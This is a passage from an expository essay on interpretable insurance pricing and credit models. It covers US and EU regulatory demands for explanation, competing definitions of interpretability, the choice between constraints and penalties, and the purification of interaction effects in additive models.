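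The pilot led to a substantially revised questionnaire, version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) published at the end of August. The NAIC planned two more rounds of comment and a vote on adoption at its autumn meeting. The new version includes a question about how the company ensures "explainability and transparency" in AI models that make or recommend decisions. The accompanying definitions cover about 28 terms, from "algorithm" to "use case", but not "explainability" or "transparency". A company could answer with a readable rating table or with attribution charts for a boosting machine, and the questionnaire gives an examiner no standard for preferring one to the other.

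The sharpest dispute was over GLMs. The American Council of Life Insurers asked the NAIC in July to exclude GLMs and GAMs, arguing that people understand them well and existing rules already cover them. The NAIC kept GLMs in. Version 5.0 describes them as a machine-learning technique that is "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination", but counts them in a separate column from generative AI and other machine learning. An examiner who finds that a company uses only GLMs can choose to ask nothing further.

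The life insurers supported their request with an analysis by the European insurance supervisor, which they summarised as finding that the risks of GLMs and GAMs come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the form of the model. This weakens the case for leaving these models out of the questionnaire, which is largely about governance. A GLM with a relativity for postcode is readable but may still charge an ethnic minority more, and readability makes this easier to discover only if someone checks. Duplication is a better objection, since regulators may already have reviewed the same GLM in a rate filing. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by letting companies refer to earlier submissions that are still current.

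### Insurance in the European Union

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU. In August 2025 it published its interpretation of existing insurance law for AI systems outside the strictest categories of the EU's AI Act, which in practice includes those that price motor and home insurance. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets different expectations for different recipients:

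- **Supervisors and auditors** should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system works.
- **Customers** who ask should learn, in simple and non-technical language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.
- **Intermediaries**, such as brokers, should know when a decision rests on an AI system, so that they can meet their own duties to customers.

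EIOPA accepts several ways of providing these explanations. An insurer can choose an explainable algorithm instead of a black box, or use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. It can also apply explanation tools such as SHAP to a black box, if it documents and addresses their assumptions and limitations. That documentation matters to supervisors because explanation tools can mislead, as Xin and colleagues show with manipulated partial dependence plots.

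EIOPA also acknowledges that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where a full explanation is impossible and no suitable alternative exists, insurers may compensate with stronger safeguards and more human oversight. EIOPA's examples are systems that process images, video and text. The exception poorly suits pricing from a table of rating factors, because GLMs and GAMs are obvious alternatives and lose little accuracy on motor data.

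Some of EIOPA's expectations concern the choice of factors, whatever the model. A motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not set prices by the driver's height or weight, which would be a proxy for sex without a legitimate reason. A GLM could show how much either factor changes the price in a single coefficient, but the insurer would still have to justify using that factor.

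The AI Act imposes heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, that class covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It also covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness. An amendment has moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2026). Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. In insurance, it therefore protects the insurer, which may have bought the system from a vendor. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, warns that people often confuse this kind of transparency with interpretability. Article 86 gives affected individuals a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

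Europe is also debating how the AI Act should treat GLMs. The Act does not apply to models outside its definition of an AI system. The Commission's guidelines put long-established uses of linear and logistic regression outside that definition, but DAV (2026), the German actuarial association, sees considerable room for interpretation over GLMs and GAMs. In April 2026 EIOPA asked the EU institutions to exclude both from the high-risk class when humans supervise them. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) reports EIOPA's argument that GLMs, which insurers have used since the 1980s, are not autonomous. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call* (2026) adds that people can readily understand, validate and challenge their outputs. EIOPA made its case again in July in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of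 GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

In July the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) asked the Commission to classify models by autonomy and human oversight rather than statistical complexity, and also to exempt "transparent methods" by name. The two proposals would exempt different models. An insurer could fit a boosting machine once, have an actuary approve it and leave it unchanged for a year. It would then be no more autonomous than a GLM, although nobody could read it, so the first proposal might exempt it too. Only the second depends on interpretability. EIOPA points out that existing insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

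### Automated decisions before the Court of Justice

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its assessment.

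The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her an algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. So a company cannot satisfy this right by publishing its model, even if an actuary would find the model simple. The formula behind the four-cell tariff is an excellent answer to a supervisor, but it would probably be a bad explanation for a customer.

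The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Fernandes Machado and Huang recommend this kind of explanation to insurers, and a company can calculate it for any model, including a black box. An attribution chart may not supply it. The chart in the earlier boosting-machine example would have misled the young driver about how much switching cars would save.

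Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the company must reveal.

The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Neither case concerned an insurance premium. Refusing someone compulsory motor cover seems likely to qualify, while quoting them 5% more than a competitor seems unlikely to.

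### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the rule's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

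For scoring systems, the commentary requires that the reasons be factors the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd, so the notice must name the age of the applicant's car if that was one. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. They may also choose among methods for picking the reasons, and the commentary describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants.

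The two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 15 points for length of credit history and 15 for the share of their credit limit in use:

| | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 (15 below) | 32 (17 below) |
| Share of limit in use | 15 | 25 (10 below) | 45 (30 below) |

The main reason is the credit history under the first method and the share of the limit in use under the second. On a long scorecard, with room for only four reasons, a factor could appear on one notice and be missing from the other. Both notices would be lawful, even though the scorecard is fully transparent to the lender. They can differ because the methods compare the applicant with different things, and the lender has to choose a comparison whatever model it uses. A black box adds a further difficulty because its factors have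 no points of their own, so the lender needs an attribution method to create them.

These notices do little for people who receive a loan at a high price. Under Regulation B, a lender does not take "adverse action" when an applicant accepts a counteroffer on worse terms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills the gap. Lenders that use credit reports to set prices must generally either warn borrowers who receive materially worse terms than others or disclose their credit scores.

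The same Act requires insurers that use credit data to notify a customer when a credit report leads to a higher charge. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's charge is higher if it exceeds the price the insurer would have offered without taking the credit score into account. Any insurer can check this by pricing the customer twice, with and without the score. In a purely multiplicative tariff, the result depends only on the credit factor's relativity, but in a boosting machine the same score might raise one customer's price and lower another's.

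A bank's model validators need an explanation too. In 2011, the two federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk. They asked banks to have informed and objective people challenge each model, and to document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. Thorough documentation of a boosting machine could meet that standard, because the guidance concerned the quality of a bank's checks rather than the form of its models.

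### Two rules that fix part of the model

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, directly restricts the prices insurers charge individuals and small employers. Premiums may vary only by area, age, tobacco use and whether the plan covers an individual or a family. Insurers may not use sex, occupation or medical history. They may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as others.

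Insurers must use a standard age curve instead of estimating the effect of age themselves. The federal government supplies one for states that have not set their own. The federal curve's relativity is 1.000 from 21 to 24, 1.278 at 40, 1.786 at 50 and 3.000 from 64 onwards. If a 21-year-old pays 400 a month, a 64-year-old in the same area and plan pays 1,200, or up to 1,800 with the tobacco surcharge.

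The list of permitted factors is a strict form of sparsity, and the age curve is a shape function set by the government. The curve is monotonic and fairly smooth, since it never falls with age and no birthday after 21 raises the premium by more than 5%. Officials chose a curve with those properties, but the statute requires only the three-to-one limit. That limit makes premiums less accurate, because the medical costs of the oldest adults are commonly estimated at nearly five times those of the youngest, and younger customers pay the difference. The rule also doesn't make the whole premium understandable, because the insurer still has to forecast the total cost of everyone it covers and can use any model to do so.

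Regulation B's rule on age is narrower. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or over). This means it must score an elderly applicant's age at least as favourably as the lender's own experience warrants, and at least as favourably as that of the most favoured younger age group.

Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 to those from 30 to 44 and 35 to those from 45 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 35. The lender must award them 35 even if its data justify only 30, unless it stops scoring age, and it must award 40 if its data justify 40.

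This rule sets a floor on one part of the curve, though people often treat it as a monotonicity rule. Points could rise until 50, fall until 61 and return to the peak from 62 onward, and the scorecard would comply with the second part of the definition. A curve that rises throughout always satisfies that part, so monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. In an additive model without age interactions, a reviewer can check the floor on a single curve. If age interacts with other factors, the reviewer has to check it across their combinations.

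Lenders sometimes build such interactions by using separate scorecards for different ages. The official commentary treats this as scoring age, so the floor applies, unless the card that includes the elderly covers a wide age range, such as everyone over 30.

### From legal demands to testable properties

The table matches each demand with a testable property of a model. "None" means that no property of the model can meet the demand, so the company has to meet it in some other way.

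| Legal demand | Who receives the result | Testable property |
|---|---|---|
| List the factors and interactions (NAIC) | State regulator | Visible main effects and interactions |
| Show that effects run in the expected direction (NAIC) | State regulator | Monotonicity, where a direction is expected |
| Give a rational reason for that direction (NAIC) | State regulator | None: the reason comes from knowledge of the risk |
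| Identify jumps between neighbouring values (NAIC) | State regulator | Smoothness, with no set limit |
| Name the five factors behind the largest premium swings (NAIC) | State regulator | Variable importance, measured against the old tariff |
| Explain the whole system (EIOPA) | Supervisors and auditors | Visible main effects and interactions, or a documented explanation tool |
| Explain the procedure and principles applied (C-203/22) | The person affected | Price change when an input changes, which any model can supply |
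| Make that explanation intelligible (EIOPA, C-203/22) | Customers | None: only tests with people can settle it |
| State the principal reasons for refusal (Regulation B) | Refused applicants | Variable importance for one applicant, against a chosen average |
| Use only permitted factors (Affordable Care Act) | Applies to the insurer | Sparsity, as a closed list |
| Follow the standard age curve (Affordable Care Act) | Applies to the insurer | A fixed shape function |
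| Give the elderly no negative value for age (Regulation B) | Applies to the lender | A floor on the age curve from 62, set by the best younger group and the lender's experience |
| Avoid unfair discrimination and unjustified proxies (state law, EU law) | Supervisors and courts | None: a readable model helps reviewers look, but the justification is a legal judgement |
| Maintain oversight, validation and records (EIOPA, US bank guidance) | Supervisors and auditors | None: these are duties of the company |

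## Why the definition depends on the domain

American regulators ask whether a motor premium moves in the expected direction as each rating factor increases. That test would not work for face-recognition software, because the effect of a single pixel has no expected direction. Rudin concludes that interpretability is domain-specific and cannot have an all-purpose definition. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin and five colleagues, gives as its first principle that an interpretable model obeys a "domain-specific set of constraints" that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand.

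### Loss, penalty and constraint

The survey also gives the principle as a formula:

minimise over f in 𝓕: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to: InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model and 𝓕 is the family it comes from, such as all GLMs with a logarithmic link. Each zᵢ is one record (in pricing, a policy with its rating factors and claims), and n is the number of records. The loss measures how badly f predicts a record, so the first part of the formula is the average error. The interpretability penalty is a number that grows as the model becomes harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up to reduce it. The constraint is a rule the chosen model must obey, even if a model that breaks it would predict better.

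Suppose one tariff has 40 terms and an average loss of 24.00, another has 12 terms and an average loss of 24.05, and each is scored by adding C times its number of terms to its loss, with lower totals being better. If C is 0.001, the totals are 24.040 and 24.062, so the long tariff scores better. If C is 0.01, they are 24.40 and 24.17, so the short one does. A limit of 15 terms would exclude the long tariff whatever the value of C. Modellers can choose C by cross-validation or by deciding how much accuracy they are willing to give up for a shorter tariff.

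The penalty and the constraint depend on the domain. In a table of data, each column means something by itself, so a model that uses fewer columns is usually easier to follow. An image classifier that used only a few pixels would be just as sparse, but no easier to understand. For photographs, the survey recommends neural networks that explain a decision by showing similar known images, or whose inner units each stand for one recognisable thing. Different tables also suit different kinds of model. Doctors and courts use scoring systems small enough to memorise, while additive models suit large collections of medical records.

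### A definition for insurance pricing

Laub and colleagues apply the principle to general insurance. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that follows domain-specific requirements in order to make "the cause and effect within the model" transparent and easy for people to understand. Their formula is:

f̂ = the f in 𝓕 that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ 𝓛(f(Xᵢ, θ), Yᵢ) + Σⱼ ωⱼ 𝒫ⱼ(θ)

Xᵢ stands for the rating factors of policy i, Yᵢ for its claims, 𝓛 for the loss and θ for the model's fitted parameters. Each requirement j can have its own penalty 𝒫ⱼ and weight ωⱼ, whereas the survey had a single C. Laub and colleagues build hard rules into 𝓕, so models that break them are never candidates and the formula no longer needs a separate line for constraints.

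They chose six requirements by inspecting the classical pricing models and reading the literature on interpretable machine learning:

| Requirement | Type | Why they included it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact description of each main effect | Interpretability | GLMs and GAMs have it |
| A clear account of which interactions the model uses and what they do | Interpretability | GLMs and GAMs have it |
| A ranking of rating factors by importance | Interpretability | GLMs and GAMs have it |
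| Sparsity: only important factors | Interpretability | Smaller models are easier to explain and quicker to fit |
| Monotonicity, where experts know the direction | Practical | Some directions are well established, such as higher premiums for worse claims records |
| Smoothness, for certain factors | Practical | Rough curves can mean that the data are too thin to trust |

They attribute neural networks' reputation as black boxes to the lack of the first three properties. They include smoothness and monotonicity so that actuaries can explain and justify the results to others. The distinction between the two types is not strict, and they add that monotonicity can also make a model more interpretable.

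The case for defining interpretability with such a list rests on three premises:

- No single definition suits every field.
- Experts in a field can list what matters there.
- A model that meets the list is interpretable.

### Can one definition serve every field?

The physicists Gambhir and colleagues take the opposite view to Rudin. They call interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic" and leave knowledge of the field to explainability. By their definition, anyone can see whether a tariff has few terms and visible effects, but judging whether the price should rise with the bonus-malus level, a score of the driver's claims record, requires knowing what the score means. Their distinction is therefore close to the one between interpretability requirements and practical requirements in pricing. They also think that how much interpretability a model needs depends heavily on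 the problem, so much of their disagreement with Rudin is about what the word should cover.

The two-route definition that Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2025 is a stronger challenge to the premise that the definition depends on the domain, because it applies to any model in any field, but only after someone has described the user and the concepts. Rudin's first principle also covers all fields in one sentence, leaving the constraints to be specified for each. The safer claim is therefore that no single checklist of tests works for both motor tariffs and X-rays.

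"Domain" is also a vague word. The contrast between pixels and columns concerns kinds of data, and one industry can use several kinds. Laub and colleagues point out that their model could take in images through a separate small network, whose contribution to each price would be exact. If a home insurer did this with photographs of roofs, the effect of the photograph would be separate from every other effect, as the list requires, but nobody could plot it as a curve. The insurer would need extra requirements, even though it would still be pricing insurance.

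### Can experts write the list?

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) wrote a list of interpretability characteristics for banking in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, while working in model risk at Wells Fargo. Their template rates a model from one to four stars on eight characteristics. Four are close to items on the insurance list: additive form, sparsity, smoothness and monotonicity. The other four are linearity, whether people can plot the effects, how the model combines inputs, and how it divides customers into segments. They give a GLM four stars overall and a GAM three and a half.

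Sudjianto and Zhang treat smoothness and monotonicity as interpretability constraints, with no separate practical category. They also value linearity, which Laub and colleagues leave out, and want the inputs to have a real meaning. Their template has an empty row for "other desired interpretability characteristics", which fits the prediction in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that trying to list every measure of interpretability would be futile, as it would be for measures of accuracy.

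Côté and Côté (2026) have since proposed a narrower test for insurance in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*. They consider Lipton's decomposability necessary but insufficient, because an insurer needs to know exactly how much each input contributes. They call a model functionally transparent if its link-scale prediction is a sum of main effects and pairwise interactions. This definition covers the two visibility requirements but not the other four.

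They also measure how much the curves change when an insurer refits the model to new data, which the six requirements omit. For each term, they square the gap between the old and new curves at every customer's value and average over customers. They then add up these averages across terms and take the square root. Suppose a refit lowers the young driver's relativity from 1.8 to 1.6. This is a change of 0.118 on the link scale, and if a fifth of customers are young and nothing else changes, the measure is about 0.053. If the same refit also raises the relativity for powerful cars from 1.5 to 1.69, a young driver with a powerful car still pays about 1,350, but the insurer's explanation of that price has changed.

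Côté and Côté tested this on three datasets, including the Belgian motor data that Laub and colleagues used. On the Belgian data, averaged over models of frequency, severity and total cost, the GLM's terms changed least, the GAM's changed most, and the curves of an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from many small trees, fell in between. Much of the GAM's instability came from its curve for car age, at high ages where data are scarce. In the boosting machine, most of the unstable interactions appeared in only one of the two versions, so an actuary who had explained such an interaction to a regulator might find it gone after the next refit. Starting the refit from the old model's predictions roughly halved the boosting machine's instability in eight of nine tests, usually with less than a 1% change in deviance.

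Who counts as an expert is also open to question. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) discusses an earlier warning that explanations should suit their audience, which may not be the domain expert. It adds that experts and engineers are the people who care most about the source of the information behind an explanation. An actuary's list may therefore be a poor guide to what policyholders need, even if it serves actuaries well. Laub and colleagues derived their list from models and literature, and report no survey of either group.

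### Is a model that meets the list interpretable?

Laub and colleagues conclude that a model is interpretable once it satisfies all the predefined requirements. Under this definition, a neural network can qualify if people can read the curves it produces, even if nobody understands the role of every parameter. *Interpretable Machine Learning* is more cautious about the formula they started from. It says the formula's solutions "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice", and that the chosen definition may need several rounds of revision with experts.

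A fixed list of requirements settles the disputes that "understandable to a human" leaves open. But the definition for pricing also includes a purpose, that people should easily understand the model, and meeting the requirements does not guarantee this.

Suppose an insurer puts the anonymous variables V4 and V17 from the earlier tree into an additive model with two smooth, rising curves. The model has visible main effects, no interactions, an easily computed importance ranking and only two inputs. It passes every test on the list, but its prices are as hard to judge as the tree's. Requiring meaningful inputs, as Sudjianto and Zhang do, would rule out this model.

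The sparsity requirement doesn't specify a number of terms, and Laub and colleagues leave it to judgement. Their final model for the Belgian data has seven main effects and five interactions. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, so even this fairly small model has more charts than most readers can keep in mind together.

The charts can also mislead when more than one set of them describes the same prices. In the four-cell tariff, being young adds 0.588 on the link scale for either kind of car. A modeller could instead set the main effect of age to zero and write an "interaction" that adds 0.588 for young drivers with either kind of car. All four prices would stay the same, but the chart of the main effect of age would show no effect instead of a large one. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several ambiguities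 in how additive models divide up a prediction, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable.

Laub and colleagues guard against this by centring every curve on zero and penalising overlap between an interaction and its main effects, though they accept a small remaining overlap. They call this precaution "not directly related to interpretability", which is hard to accept. If an interaction has absorbed the effect of age, a reader who sees a flat line for age will draw the wrong conclusion about the tariff, however exact the line is.

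Even with one agreed way of dividing up the prediction, the data may not determine which curves are right. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different fitting methods can produce equally accurate additive models that differ from or even contradict each other. Models that used very few variables could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. A sparser tariff can therefore be easier to read but describe the customers less accurately.

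Some of the six requirements are not necessary either. An actuary can easily read a curve that dips at one bonus-malus level, and finds the dip by reading the curve. Ranking inputs by importance does not distinguish readable models from black boxes, because separate methods can also rank the inputs of a boosting machine. The two visibility requirements matter most, because a pricing model is very hard to check without them. A model that meets them is ready to be tested on actual readers.

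### Is the list circular?

Because the list comes from models that actuaries already accept, it was bound to classify GLMs and GAMs as interpretable. A critic could say that the list measures resemblance to a GLM, and that actuaries find GLMs clear mainly because they have used them for decades.

One defense of the definition is that definitions often start from clear cases, and this one does more than repeat them. It counts a new kind of model, the Actuarial NAM, as interpretable, and it can exclude a familiar one, such as a GLM with hundreds of separate variables. American regulators also ask about rating factors, interactions, directions and sudden jumps for their own legal reasons, so most of the definition's requirements have some support from outside the models.

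Despite this reply, the choice of examples still affects the list. Laub and colleagues mention decision trees among the models that actuaries widely consider interpretable, but a tree's price jumps at every split, so it does badly on smoothness. Had they started from trees, they might have asked for short paths and few final groups. Although the list favors models that resemble GLMs, it omits stability under refitting, one of the GLM's best qualities in the tests by Côté and Côté. Evidence from people who use the models would be the best way to avoid this circularity, since it does not depend on which models actuaries already accepted.

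### Whose cause and effect?

Thampi's definition of interpretability concerns cause and effect within the model. The Actuarial NAM's curves for the Belgian data associate older policyholders and older cars with fewer claims. The curve for the car's age describes an effect within the model, so it does not establish that a driver who swaps a new car for an old one will have fewer accidents. People who keep old cars may drive less.

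Rudin makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. Explaining the model is enough for many purposes. A customer can verify a premium, and a supervisor can check for a forbidden factor, without knowing what causes accidents. American regulators do not expect insurers to prove causation. But an insurer that wants to advise customers on safer driving needs causal evidence, and making a pricing model transparent does not provide it.

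The wording could still mislead because, as Lipton warned, a factor's effect can change when other terms enter the model. When Laub and colleagues added interactions to their Belgian model, the main effects of driver's age, car's age, latitude and longitude became less important. The model now attributed to pairs of factors some of what it had attributed to each factor alone, though nothing about the drivers had changed. "How the inputs determine the price" would describe what the requirements deliver without suggesting more.

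### Constraints and penalties

An insurer can enforce a requirement with a constraint or encourage it with a penalty. Suppose the data give a relativity of 1.20 for one bonus-malus level and 1.15 for the next, which is for drivers with a worse record. The actuary thinks this fall is due to chance. With a penalty, the actuary could choose the two relativities that minimise the squared distance from the data values plus C times the size of any fall. If C is 0.02, the best fit is 1.19 and 1.16, so the worse drivers still pay less. If C is 0.05 or more, both levels get 1.175. A constraint that forbids any fall also gives 1.175 for both, with no C to choose. If next year's data show a fall of 0.08, the penalty with C at 0.05 leaves a fall of 0.03 in the tariff, while the constraint leaves none.

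For this reason Laub and colleagues build monotonicity into the model's architecture. They represent each monotonic curve by a grid of values that must stay in order during training. Barbiero and colleagues explain in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a term in the loss encourages a property near the training data, while a suitable architecture guarantees it even for inputs unlike any in the training set. This matters when an insurer quotes for a combination of age, car and driving record it has never covered.

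Laub and colleagues smooth their curves by penalizing sharp bends. They tried 150 combinations of settings on the Belgian data, including the weight of this penalty, and kept the one with the lowest deviance on the validation data. They therefore chose how smooth the curves should be based on predictive accuracy, with no standard for what an actuary could explain. In their simulations, curves chosen this way missed some true turning points when the data had little noise. With heavy noise, the curves were more jagged than the true ones, and Laub and colleagues judged that the penalty had been too weak.

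Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, object to using fixed penalties of this kind for non-negotiable requirements. The penalty weight sets a trade-off, and the modeller learns only after training what level of the property that weight produced. In one experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or above. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the model meets the target reached 70% with 15 of 20 settings. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

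The problem is less serious for a GLM. If the loss and the constraints are convex, which roughly means that any local minimum is also the best fit overall, some penalty weight gives the same answer as the constraint, though the modeller still has to find it. Neural networks, including the small ones in the Actuarial NAM, have no such guarantee. A constraint on an average over the training data, like the 70% target, may also fail on new customers, whereas one that fixes the order of the values on a curve holds for everyone.

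Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, and smoothness is often such a preference. Regulators who look for price jumps between neighbouring ages set no limit on their size. But an insurer could set its own limit, for example that one extra year of age may never change the price by more than 5%, and validators could check the price curve against it. Raising the limit to 8% would then mean changing a written rule, whereas lowering the weight on a smoothness penalty could pass for routine tuning.

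## Transparent main effects and interactions

A pricing model has transparent main effects and interactions if its charts, one curve for each rating factor and one surface for each interaction, fully account for every price. Adding up a customer's values from these charts gives the model's prediction on the link scale. Laub and colleagues ask for an "exact description" of each main effect but only a clear description of the interactions. The interactions need an equally exact description, because leaving one out makes the total wrong.

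The usual model of this kind is the additive model with pairs:

g(μ) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here μ is the expected outcome, such as claim frequency, g is the link function and β is a constant. Each fᵢ is the curve for one rating factor, and each fᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of factors. With a logarithmic link, the price is a base amount multiplied by one relativity from each curve and surface. Lou, Caruana and colleagues named these models GA²Ms, for generalized additive models plus interactions, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013).

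Models usually stop at pairs because a pair's effect fits on one heatmap, a grid that uses colour for the value in each cell. Three factors need a stack of heatmaps, one for each value of the third factor. There are also more triples to consider, since nine rating factors have 36 pairs and 84 triples. Triples need more data too. A surface for two factors with 20 values each has 400 cells, and a third such factor makes 8,000, many of them without a single claim. *LIT-LVM* (2025), a paper on interaction terms, calls pairs the usual "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability. The limit is a convention, and *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, in the open-source library InterpretML, accepts terms with three or more factors.

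Some researchers think that even pairwise interactions are hard to read. *BAM* (2026) argues that surfaces with unrestricted shapes make a model difficult to interpret intuitively, so it allows only surfaces built from an ellipse, whose geometry a reader can get directly from the fitted parameters. A free-form surface still accounts exactly for the price, since anyone can look up any cell, but seeing the pattern across 400 cells is much harder.

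### Interactions depend on the scale

Two rating factors interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Whether they do can depend on how people measure the effect, as the four-cell tariff shows:

| | Ordinary car | Powerful car | Effect of power in money | Effect of power in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced driver | 500 | 750 | +250 | +0.405 |
| Young driver | 900 | 1,350 | +450 | +0.405 |

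The two effects differ by 200 in money, so age and power interact on that scale, but they are equal in logarithms, so there is no interaction on the link scale. If the insurer instead charged the young driver with the powerful car 1,150, the powerful car would cost everybody 250 more and there would be no interaction in money. The model would then need an interaction of −0.160 on the link scale, which is a relativity of 0.85 for that one cell.

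Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss the same puzzle in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* for the product x₁·x₂, the textbook example of an interaction. The logarithm of this product is log x₁ + log x₂, which contains no interaction. An insurer may therefore be right to tell an American regulator that its tariff contains no interactions, even though a young customer is also right to complain that a powerful car adds more to their premium than to their parents'.

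The same problem arises with loans. Suppose a borrower has a 4% probability of default, one risk factor multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another doubles them. The probability is 5.9% with the first factor, 7.7% with the second and 11.1% with both. The scorecard has no interaction in log-odds, but having both factors adds about 1.5 percentage points more than the two separate increases combined. Interest rates depend on the probability, so the borrower pays for an interaction that does not appear on the scorecard. A claim about interactions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale, which for an additive pricing model is the link scale.

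### One set of prices, many sets of charts

Even on a fixed scale, the prices do not determine the charts, as the earlier example of a flat curve for age showed. Let x₁ be 1 for a young driver and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for a powerful car and 0 otherwise. The product x₁·x₂ equals 1 only for a young driver with a powerful car, so it looks like an interaction with no main effects. But the same function can be written as:

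x₁·x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

This version has a constant, two main effects and a checkerboard surface that is +0.25 when the two inputs match and −0.25 when they differ. Lengerich and colleagues point out that a function equal to 1 when *either* input is 1 has the same main effects and the same checkerboard with its signs reversed. The "both" and "either" functions therefore differ only in the constant and the sign of the checkerboard, although they sound like different kinds of interaction.

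Consider the earlier boosting machine that charges 500 and adds 300 only for young drivers with powerful cars. Two sets of charts give exactly these prices, apart from rounding:

| | Charts A | Charts B |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | 500 | 562 |
| Young / experienced driver | 1 / 1 | 1.125 / 0.889 |
| Powerful / ordinary car | 1 / 1 | 1.125 / 0.889 |
| Interaction: young driver, powerful car | 1.6 | 1.125 |
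| Interaction: experienced driver, ordinary car | 1 | 1.125 |
| Interaction: the other two cells | 1 | 0.889 |

An actuary using charts A would tell a supervisor that age has no effect on its own. Using charts B, the same actuary would report that young drivers pay about 26% more than experienced ones, before accounting for the interaction. Both statements are correct, and each customer's price is the same with either set of charts.

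GLMs with interactions have this ambiguity too. Suppose a GLM contains driver's age, engine power in horsepower and their product, with a coefficient of −0.030 for age and 0.0002 for the product. The −0.030 is the effect of one more year of age for a car with zero horsepower. Subtracting 100 from every car's horsepower before fitting the GLM changes the age coefficient to −0.010, and subtracting 150 changes it to zero, but all three GLMs produce the same prices.

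### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues propose a rule for choosing one set of charts: an interaction should contain only what the main effects cannot express. The rule comes from a decomposition called the functional ANOVA. It requires every row and every column of a surface to average zero, after weighting each cell by how common it is. In symbols, for every value of xⱼ:

Σ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 0, adding over all values of xᵢ

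and the same with the two factors swapped. Here w is the weight of a cell, such as its share of policies. The main effects must also average zero, so that the constant holds the overall level. As long as the weighting is not degenerate (two factors that always move together would make it so), only one set of charts satisfies these conditions.

To convert any other set into this one, Lengerich and colleagues "purify" the model. They subtract the average of each row of a surface from that row and add it to the matching main effect. Then they do the same with the columns, and repeat until all the row and column averages are zero. Finally, they move the averages of the main effects into the constant. Each step moves an amount from one part of the model to another, so the prices stay the same.

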